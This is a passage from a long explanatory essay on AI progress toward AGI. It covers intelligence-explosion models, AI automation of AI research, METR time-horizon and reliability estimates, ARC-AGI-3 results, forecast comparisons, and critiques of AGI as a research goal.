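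Ord expects the slowdown to begin sooner. In February 2026, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*. One reason is that reinforcement learning began as a small share of the compute used to train a model, so companies could increase it with little effect on the total. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute on learning from text and 1 on reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once the company uses 100 units on each, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord thought that companies had about one tenfold increase left that would add little to the total, and enough compute for roughly one more after that.

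He also thinks benchmarks make recent progress look broader than it is, because reinforcement learning mainly improves skills with checkable answers. And some of the past growth in compute came from moving existing chip production to AI, which companies can't do indefinitely.

His forecast for 2027 can't be tested yet. He also expected some slowdown in 2026, though not necessarily much, and METR's results for that year show no clear sign of one. In July 2026, his median date for AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science was 2038. His 80% range ran from about three years away to more than a century away.

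### How AI could speed up its own progress

Both forecasts could be too pessimistic if AI does enough of the research for recursive self-improvement to begin. Software improvements can feed back into research quickly because a company can use a new model almost as soon as it is ready, whereas new chips require factories.

Chan and colleagues examine whether this could cause an "intelligence explosion", in which AI makes years of progress in months or less. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They claim that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. They also claim that preliminary evidence suggests an explosion could follow, though they do not claim that one is certain or has begun.

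By one estimate, if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Better algorithms would then increase that number without any new chips. If efficiency tripled each year, the number would grow 100-fold in about four years, and if efficiency rose 60-fold each year, that growth would take a little over one year.

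More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the easiest ideas go first. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses a standard economic model of research to compare the two effects. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, the model is

dA/dt = A^(1 − b + l)

where A is the quality of the software, l measures how much better software adds to research output, and b measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Time is in units that make the constant in front equal to 1. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, A^(l − b). If l equals b, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. If l is larger, the rate rises as the software improves, and if l is smaller, it falls.

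Each doubling of A takes 2^(b − l) times as long as the last. The table shows how long a series of doublings would take if b = 1 and the first doubling took a year.

| l | Length of each doubling compared with the last | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 3.9 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 1.0 | 1 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 7.9 years | 30 years | 273 years |

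With l = 1.2, A becomes infinite after about 7.7 years. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality, since some limit would presumably stop it first. The model could still describe a long period of very fast progress before it reaches that limit.

Software quality has no natural unit, so we can choose a scale on which b = 1. On that scale, researchers call l the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if returns stayed that high after full automation and nothing else limited progress, its pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. They stress that the estimates rely on limited data and simplified models.

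### Experiments, chips and time

This model assumes that research needs only researchers, but AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. Suppose that labour contributes a share s of research output and experiments contribute the rest. If the compute available for experiments stays fixed, only the labour part grows with A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = A^(1 − b + sl)

With b = 1 and l = 1.2, growth is now faster than exponential only if s is above 0.83. If labour and experiments matter equally, each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last. In the extreme case, where extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, A rises by the same amount each year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

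Nobody knows which case is closest to the truth. Chan and colleagues report that fixed compute would probably prevent an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Fixed compute might not prevent one if researchers can learn enough by extrapolating from small experiments, which they already do to some extent.

Training also takes time, and the largest runs can last three months or more. Ord calls the time each pass through the feedback loop takes the "generation time", and shows that growth can become infinite by a particular date only if this shrinks towards zero. If every generation took at least three months, progress could still be faster than exponential, because each generation could bring a larger improvement than the last. Companies may be able to shorten the loop by repeatedly improving one model instead of training each new one from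 scratch, but it is unclear by how much.

A wider feedback loop might provide more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which better technology speeds up research in other fields and higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce infinite growth within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't change the result if automation advances quickly enough. Davidson and colleagues describe the simulation as simple, and it assumes full automation of software research, which hasn't happened yet.

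### Many weak researchers or a few good ones

Ord points out that the basic model describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, because A measures how much work the AI does. In that model, enough copies of a mediocre researcher can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible, since it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

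He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less compute. Progress can keep accelerating by itself only if the returns to research are above 1 for both, and the lower of the two determines how fast it goes.

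Tadepalli finds returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), which he estimates from METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Returns of 1.07 are barely enough for self-sustaining acceleration, since each doubling would take about 95% as long as the last. When he varied his estimates within their uncertainties, self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of simulations.

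The result depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, which is uncertain. Progress never accelerated by itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it did in 85% of those with the fastest. An explosion is therefore much more plausible if efficiency improves about 60-fold a year than if it improves 3-fold. Tadepalli's model also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments or training, and including them would presumably lower the 49% figure.

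### How much research AI does now

AI already writes most of the code at some of the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that Claude leads, with only high-level human supervision, rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this last figure, so it would be more convincing if outsiders could repeat them.

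An automated AI system has also come up with research ideas, run experiments and written a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Ord doubts that programming is the main limit on research. Researchers also have to invent new approaches and choose which experiments to run, and he thinks AI has not yet shown that it can do this well.

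AI can do a large share of the work and still speed up the whole project only modestly. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the work instantly and people take as long as before to do the rest. The project then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. If f is 26%, it goes only 1.35 times as fast, and f must reach 50% to double the pace. This is one reason Anthropic's index could rise so steeply while the company found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

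The outside evidence is also mixed. METR found that Anthropic's capability scores had accelerated, but extra compute could explain some of that. In September 2026, Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. Flat results would be surprising if AI were already greatly accelerating research at both companies, but a few months of one company's data can't rule that out.

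Citing a July 2026 analysis by the economist Tom Cunningham and others, Chan and colleagues conclude that automation has not raised productivity enough for an explosion. They add that newer systems are probably approaching the level needed. To check this, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, but companies mostly don't publish those figures.

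Sarma and colleagues suggest a simpler warning sign. They think forecasters who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. If Anthropic's index kept gaining about 25 points every six months, it would pass 50% in early 2027. Even the simple formula above would then predict a doubling of the pace, which should be large enough to measure, though passing 50% wouldn't show that the feedback had become self-sustaining.

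## Would a curve that keeps rising arrive at AGI?

If the spending continues, the drivers of progress persist, and the time horizon keeps doubling, it will eventually pass any given length, including a year of work. Whether that would be AGI depends on what a long horizon on software tasks implies about ability in other kinds of work.

### Seven doublings to a work-year

If the horizon is now h and doubles every d months, it reaches a target H after

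time = d × log₂(H/h)

METR's highest estimate is at least 16 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long, or 7 doublings. The table shows how long it would take to reach this and other targets from there.

| Target | Hours | Doublings | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 167 | 3.4 | 14 months | 2 years |
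| One year | 2,000 | 7.0 | 28 months | 4 years |
| Three years | 6,000 | 8.6 | 34 months | 5 years |
| A 40-year career | 80,000 | 12.3 | 4 years | 7 years |

The horizon would reach one year in mid-2028 at the faster pace and in spring 2030 at the slower one. The choice of target horizon has little effect on the date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, cut the horizon he would require of an automated coder from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change brings his date forward by only six months.

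Errors in the starting point don't matter much either. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but that would move the dates by only about five months at the faster pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The blogger couldn't test whether METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks. If it had, METR has underestimated how long those tasks are and how fast the horizon has grown.

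The calculation also treats every doubling as an equal step. That assumption fails for the short tasks Fithian identified, but he found that for tasks longer than 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly evenly with the logarithm of human time. This gives some support for extending the line, although 2,000 hours is far beyond the length of METR's old tasks.

### What half-success is worth

The usual time horizon requires only a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept from a person. METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%.

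We can use METR's success curve to estimate the horizon at other rates. For a success rate p, the task length is

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The two estimates for Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.58, which gives the other rows of this table.

| Success rate | Horizon of Opus 4.5 | Doublings behind the 50% horizon | Delay at 4 months each |
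|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 0 | none |
| 80% | 27 min | 3.4 | 14 months |
| 90% | about 7 min | 5.4 | 22 months |
| 99% | about 7 s | 11.3 | 45 months |

The last row is only an illustration. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at about the same rate as the others. If they do, requiring higher reliability delays the date by a fixed number of months. Naam puts Mythos's horizon at about 4 hours at 80% success, so reaching a work-year would take nine doublings, or three years at the faster pace.

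Succeeding half the time can be enough when someone can easily check the result, because a company can run a model several times and keep an attempt that works. But on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent only on the rest. Even unlimited retries would have solved only about two thirds of these tasks.

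Reliability matters more when nobody checks the intermediate steps. If a project needs all ten of its parts to succeed, and each has an independent 50% chance, the project succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% each, it succeeds about once in nine.

Data from real work suggest that reliability may be improving more slowly than the length of tasks AI can sometimes complete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, gives its agents' success rates on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit METR's curve to the middle of each range, the 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, doubling roughly every five months, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16.

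This is a rough calculation from four percentages, and the 80% figures extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those OpenAI reported. Still, the 16-minute figure matches the estimate Naam reached after adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. If the pattern is real, AI agents are getting much better at completing long tasks some of the time but only slightly better at completing short ones reliably. The date when agents reach a 50% work-year horizon would then be a poor guide to when anyone could leave an agent to work for a year.

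### From software to everything else

METR warns that even an 8-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs. Most jobs involve working with other people towards goals that a computer program can't score. When METR graded AI agents' work as a whole, instead of only running automatic tests, the agents did substantially worse. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

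Success rates can vary widely even within one company's AI research. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

It is unclear how far progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to other tasks. Newsroom America quotes Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI evaluation, saying he is not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. If horizons for open-ended work double as quickly as those for software, they will lag by only a few years. If they are growing slowly, software horizons could pass one year while much of the economy's work was still beyond what models could do.

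Long software tasks may test more than programming, because someone who spends a year on a project learns from it, remembers what failed and changes the plan. METR counts only tasks that can't easily be split up, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task. A model with a true one-year horizon would therefore need long-term memory or a good substitute for it. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory in Hendrycks and colleagues' test, but the results of another test suggest that software that manages a model's notes might be such a substitute.

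### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, a non-profit, designs puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 test is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach the goal. People can solve all of the games.

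When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7%, and 99.9% on a second run under different conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two runs differed in their harness, the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The other harness used OpenAI features that carry the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

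The same features had already greatly improved an older model's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level in the standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and compress its history. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level.

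TNW also points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness, which is still an enormous gain. Whether the 99.9% counts towards AGI depends on whether AGI can include software besides the model. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness. A customer might not care, since anyone can buy the model and use the features together.

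Astra also did well on efficiency, which ARC Prize measures by counting moves. The baseline for each level was the median number of moves among the people who completed it, from a pool of about 500 members of the public. With OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of AI on efficiency. But its cheapest full run of Astra cost over $17,000, while it paid people about $13 per game attempted.

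ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change", but its own analysis suggests how steadier progress could produce one. It found that models tend to flounder until they understand a game's mechanics, and then play about as efficiently as people. So gradual improvement in understanding could turn many failures into successes at once, much as gradual improvement in range suddenly put planes ahead of ships. Astra's gains elsewhere were smaller. TNW reports that its initial score on a broad index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, was the same as that of the model it replaced.

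OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model "saturates" the test. ARC Prize agrees that Astra passed the test but doesn't call it AGI, and had warned at the test's launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most other problems. If ARC Prize is right, even a curve that climbs from zero to 100% on a test designed with AGI in mind doesn't establish that AGI has arrived.

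### An argument from a flat line

ARC Prize's previous test, ARC-AGI-2, once seemed to support the opposite conclusion. In April 2025 a sceptic predicted that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent at the start of 2030, partly because OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5 would all score about 0% on ARC-AGI-2. The test was supposed to be a low bar, yet their progress on it would be a flat line.

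Someone replied that models might not have grasped such puzzles yet and could jump to high scores within a generation or two. Less than 18 months later, Astra scored 62.7% on the harder successor. The forecast for 2030 may still be right, but this argument for it failed because a score stuck at zero doesn't measure how far below the threshold a system is.

The sceptic's other point, that a high score wouldn't show that a system was AGI, has held up better. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's competition, describes very small networks, with 7 million parameters (adjustable numbers), that performed competitively on ARC puzzles. They repeatedly improved their answer to a puzzle, using feedback on each attempt. Nobody would call a network of that size generally intelligent, so a system can do well on these puzzles without being good at much else.

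### Is AGI a milestone?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that it is a mistake to look for the moment when AGI arrives. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a clear milestone for the Manhattan Project. Everyone could see whether the bomb had exploded, and its use immediately affected the war and world politics. They expect AGI to have no such observable moment of arrival and no such immediate effects.

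Their first argument is that no capability threshold has special significance. They imagine a much more competent version of o3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, that can find any web page and run any program. It would be superhuman at chess because it could download a chess engine. It might satisfy several definitions of AGI and still fail at many real tasks, partly because it couldn't learn new skills from experience. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no particular reason to act that day.

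The dispute over Astra supports them, since people who saw the same results disagreed about what had been achieved. But a gradual change can still be large. No single day separates childhood from adulthood, yet adults can do things that children can't, and parents are right to plan for their children growing up.

Their second argument is that the effects will come slowly even if capability advances quickly. Companies have to develop useful products, retrain staff and reorganise work, and governments have to settle the rules. This took decades with electricity, computing and the internet. Meanwhile, people move to tasks that machines can't yet do, so what counts as "most economically valuable work" keeps changing. On this view, we could only tell in retrospect that a system had been transformative.

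### Adoption so far

The evidence on adoption mostly fits the second argument. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, the share would take more than two years to double, while METR's time horizon has been doubling about every four months. The share includes firms that use AI for very little.

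Even where people use AI, much of the gain can fail to reach customers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang on programmers. AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Evidently, something other than writing code was the main limit on how much useful software people got.

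These figures describe systems that still need a lot of help. An AI that could do whatever a remote worker does might spread much faster than electricity did, because firms had to rebuild factories around electric motors but already know how to hire remote workers. The slow spread of today's tools is therefore only moderate evidence about how quickly firms would adopt AGI.

A different reply is that the most consequential use of AI, automating AI research, needs hardly any adoption, because a single AI company can do it without waiting for hospitals, banks or governments to change how they work. METR's study of Anthropic provides some support for this. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the company's acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. Staff using the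 best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive.

If staff correctly estimated that they had become 12 times as productive, the fact that the pace of progress only about doubled suggests that AI companies have bottlenecks too. The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

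This reply weakens the claim that progress must move at the speed of society, at least for AI capabilities, but it doesn't show that new capabilities would quickly change the rest of the economy. The same hospitals, banks and governments would still have to adopt a model developed in a fully automated laboratory.

### Claims that AGI is already here

Some people think the curve has already reached AGI. A comment article in *Nature* argued this in 2026, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said it more than once. According to R&D World, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had achieved AGI, meaning an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. On a later earnings call, reported in TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*, he limited the claim to "many tasks" and called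 such milestones "kind of senseless". He would rather ask whether AI does useful work and generates "profitable tokens", a standard that suits his commercial interests because Nvidia sells the chips.

Huang's billion-dollar app would be a much narrower achievement than matching people across most cognitive tasks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, uses a broader standard and gave a less definite answer in 2026, telling an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there". He called current models "jagged", meaning superhuman at many tasks but still bad at some basic ones.

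The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that jaggedness reveals a basic flaw. In a talk at the Royal Society in October 2025, before the claims above, he described language models as imitators that people mistake for thinkers. They do well on material like their training data but can fail badly outside it, for example by mislabeling the parts of an elephant or drawing five hands instead of three. He has made this argument about neural networks since 1998. He says that more data and computing haven't solved the problem, and that the trend of improvement from scaling, like Moore's law, is not a law of nature.

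Astra's results count against the strong form of this argument, because ARC Prize designed its games to be unlike anything in the training data. Marcus's examples also go out of date quickly, since newer models often fix the mistakes of older ones. But his general point still works against Huang. A list of tasks that AI can do, however long, leaves out the tasks that it can't, and most definitions of AGI require both its abilities and its limits to be similar to a person's.

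### Dates and what they are dates of

The forecasts below cover events as different as automating AI research and automating every job. The dates are medians unless the table says otherwise.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research | likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
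| Brockman, 2026 | AI that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer | by about 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A stricter version that includes robotics | October 2032 |
| Ord, July 2026 | AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science | 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
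| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The Metaculus dates come from the forecasting site's list of AGI questions. The 2050 date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) and is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The institute's superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 2047 on the same condition.

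Some of the spread comes from differing definitions. Full automation of labour comes last partly because, as Sarma and colleagues note, it requires economic deployment as well as capability. They add that rewording a question about the same milestone can change the answer by 10 to 15 years.

But definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone is close to the one in the institute's survey, yet the project gives it roughly even odds before 2028, while the survey's median is more than twenty years later. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The disagreement seems to be largely about whether AI will soon greatly accelerate its own development.

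Forecasts also change quickly. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task became 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median date for an AI that can take over AI research went from about 2030 to 2027, largely because of METR's report on Anthropic. The report is uncertain evidence for a three-year change, because METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true pace had been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its earlier one.

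Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should have moved their dates months earlier and that some are now overreacting. He puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development substantially, though its forecasters are urging companies and governments to do so.

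## Is AGI a sensible goal for research?

People who want companies to slow down AGI development usually assume that AGI is something definite. Other critics think AGI would be a poor goal for research even if it were safe and decades away. Some find the idea too vague to guide research. Others, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, say that no intelligence is general, so the term describes nothing.

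Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case against the vagueness in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six "traps" that keep AI researchers from choosing good goals. They claim that talk of AGI makes each trap worse, not that AGI created any of them. To support that claim, they have to show that a trap is common in AI research and also give some reason to think it would do less harm if people stopped aiming at AGI.

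### A goal that nobody has pinned down

The trap they call the Illusion of Consensus is thinking that people share a goal because they use the same word. Salvaggio (2025), one of the paper's authors, gives an example in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*. The journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, began a conversation with an AI that could do "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer" and ended with systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that calculators and automated telephone switchboards would meet the second description. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has suggested another test, which is whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1 million.

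But researchers often make progress with words they disagree about. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that arguments over the meaning of "privacy" and "fairness" are healthy. The harm comes from forgetting that people disagree, which they can avoid by saying which definition they mean. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit Morris and colleagues with doing this. This trap is therefore a good reason to define AGI, but only a weak one for abandoning it.

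The charge of "Supercharging Bad Science" is more serious. If researchers don't say exactly what they are trying to show, no result can prove them wrong. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a claim that a model had something like "imagination" because it could link objects to their wider visual context. They also think researchers confuse engineering with science. Salvaggio compares this to building a bridge that bears weight and concluding that bridges understand gravity. Researchers can also explore their data, find something interesting and present it as if they had predicted it. This is easier when they predicted only that their system would be a step towards AGI.

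These are real problems, but the paper offers no evidence that they are worse in research aimed at AGI than in the rest of the field. One of its examples, the typical machine-learning paper that reports an accuracy score without a clear hypothesis, has nothing to do with AGI. Pursuing AGI has also led people to design demanding tests, including those of ARC Prize and of Hendrycks and colleagues. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues expect ARC Prize's tests to become one more score for companies to chase. They were partly right, since OpenAI based its claims for Astra on the higher of its two ARC-AGI-3 scores. But ARC Prize published both scores and declined to call Astra AGI.

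Programmers speak of "technical debt" when they put off work that will cost more to do later. Builders of AI systems take on Generality Debt when they put off deciding what a system is for, because a general system is supposed to do everything. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality", from the range of tasks a system can do to how much its performance surprises people, and complain that most papers don't specify which one applies. A system meant for every purpose is also hard to test, because engineers normally test a product under the specific conditions in which people will use it. Salvaggio's example of Generality Debt is people who accept rising energy use now because they hope AGI will tell us how to solve the climate crisis.

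Leaving the purpose open can also be useful. The engineers who built the first general-purpose computers didn't have spreadsheets or video games in mind, and a committee that insisted on specific uses might have asked for better calculators. Buyers still had to decide what each computer was for, but they could do that later and test their own programs. Customers can do the same with a general AI model but not with a machine that doesn't exist yet, so the objection is much stronger against promises about the climate than against general models as products.

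### Who chooses the goal

The other three traps concern the people and interests behind a goal. Presuming Value-Neutrality means treating a goal as purely technical when it contains judgements about what matters. For example, the "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's definition includes designing advertisements but not looking after your own parents, so a company could reach the goal without building anything that helps you look after them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also criticise more abstract proposals, such as the "universal intelligence" of Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, for leaving out the social goals behind them.

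Any goal contains such judgements, including the goals the critics prefer, so it matters whether other people can see them. Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten abilities 10% of the total score. That is also a judgement, but anyone who thinks memory matters more than speed can change the weights and recalculate the score.

A Goal Lottery occurs when luck or incentives decide which goals people adopt. Deep learning succeeded in the 2010s partly because suitable chips were available. Money can also influence which goals people adopt. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft signed an agreement under which OpenAI achieves AGI only when its systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024, and a majority thought that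 technology companies played too big a role in setting research priorities.

A goal can be good even if people adopted it through luck or greed. AGI was also an unfashionable goal for a long time. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) notes in a report on the future of the field that before deep learning took off, even many machine-learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". The incentives have since reversed to favor AGI, so the objection is much fairer to the field today.

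The last trap, Normalized Exclusion, is leaving out the people whom AI will affect and the experts who know most about its uses. Salvaggio notes that labour unions have had little say in AGI, although most people agree that its purpose is to transform work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas, a failure that persisted more than eight years after people first reported it. But such software is a narrow system, so giving up on AGI would not have prevented the failure.

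The link to AGI is stronger when it comes to money. Companies are trying to reach AGI with enormous amounts of computing power, and even the best universities have a small fraction of what those companies use. General models do let outsiders build things they could never have afforded otherwise, but using a model doesn't give them any influence over what the company builds next.

### What the critics want instead

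Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations. Researchers should state their goals precisely enough for others to judge whether they are worthwhile. The field should pursue many goals by many routes, and divide its computing power more evenly among them. It should also involve users, experts from other disciplines, the workers who label data and the people whom the research will affect in choosing goals.

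They also admit that they can't rule out that better definitions of AGI would be enough. They still prefer to drop the goal, partly because people usually adopt it to unite the field behind one vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think that the words "intelligence" and "generality" will feed hype however carefully researchers define them. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

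That goal is at least as vague as AGI, and people have disagreed about it for much longer. OpenAI could accept it without changing anything, since the company already promises "safe and beneficial AGI" in its charter.

The recommendation to pursue many goals is more persuasive, because it doesn't depend on AGI being a confused idea. If most of the chips and researchers go to one approach and it fails, the field will have little to fall back on. This is a reason to limit how much of the field pursues AGI, but AGI could still be one of the many goals.

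### Are people general?

LeCun objects that even a precise definition of AGI would describe something impossible or give it the wrong name. In December 2025, as he was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people seem general only to themselves. For example, we are terrible at chess because our brains don't have enough memory to search through many possible moves. Computers easily beat us at chess, but robots still can't do what any cat can.

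Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said a general system could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He called human brains and today's large AI models "approximate Turing Machines", after the mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

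The point about Turing machines sets too low a standard for general intelligence. A home computer from 1982 could also compute anything computable, given unlimited time and memory, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. LeCun's standard is too strict, because nothing could ever meet it. In ordinary English, "general" usually means "broad". A general hospital can't cure every illness, but the name still distinguishes it from an eye clinic.

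Hassabis's remark about chess is better evidence, since it shows that people can learn to do things far removed from anything evolution prepared them for. It is compatible with LeCun's claim that people play chess badly, because people can learn a broad range of things and still perform far below the best possible level at most of them.

The two men also disagree less about current AI than their exchange suggests. LeCun called people who expected AGI within a year or two "delusional". A month later, Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos that Hassabis had said the systems of the time were "nowhere near" AGI.

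### The no-free-lunch argument

In February 2026, LeCun and three colleagues set out the full argument for his position in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They start from the premise that evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world. In their view, even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. They conclude that a definition of AGI based on human abilities contradicts itself, because human abilities aren't general. They add that people are very useful anyway, so AI doesn't have to be general to be useful.

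A defender of the goal could answer these points by renaming it "human-level AI". Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the name matters because it encourages researchers to imitate people, which they consider too modest an aim.

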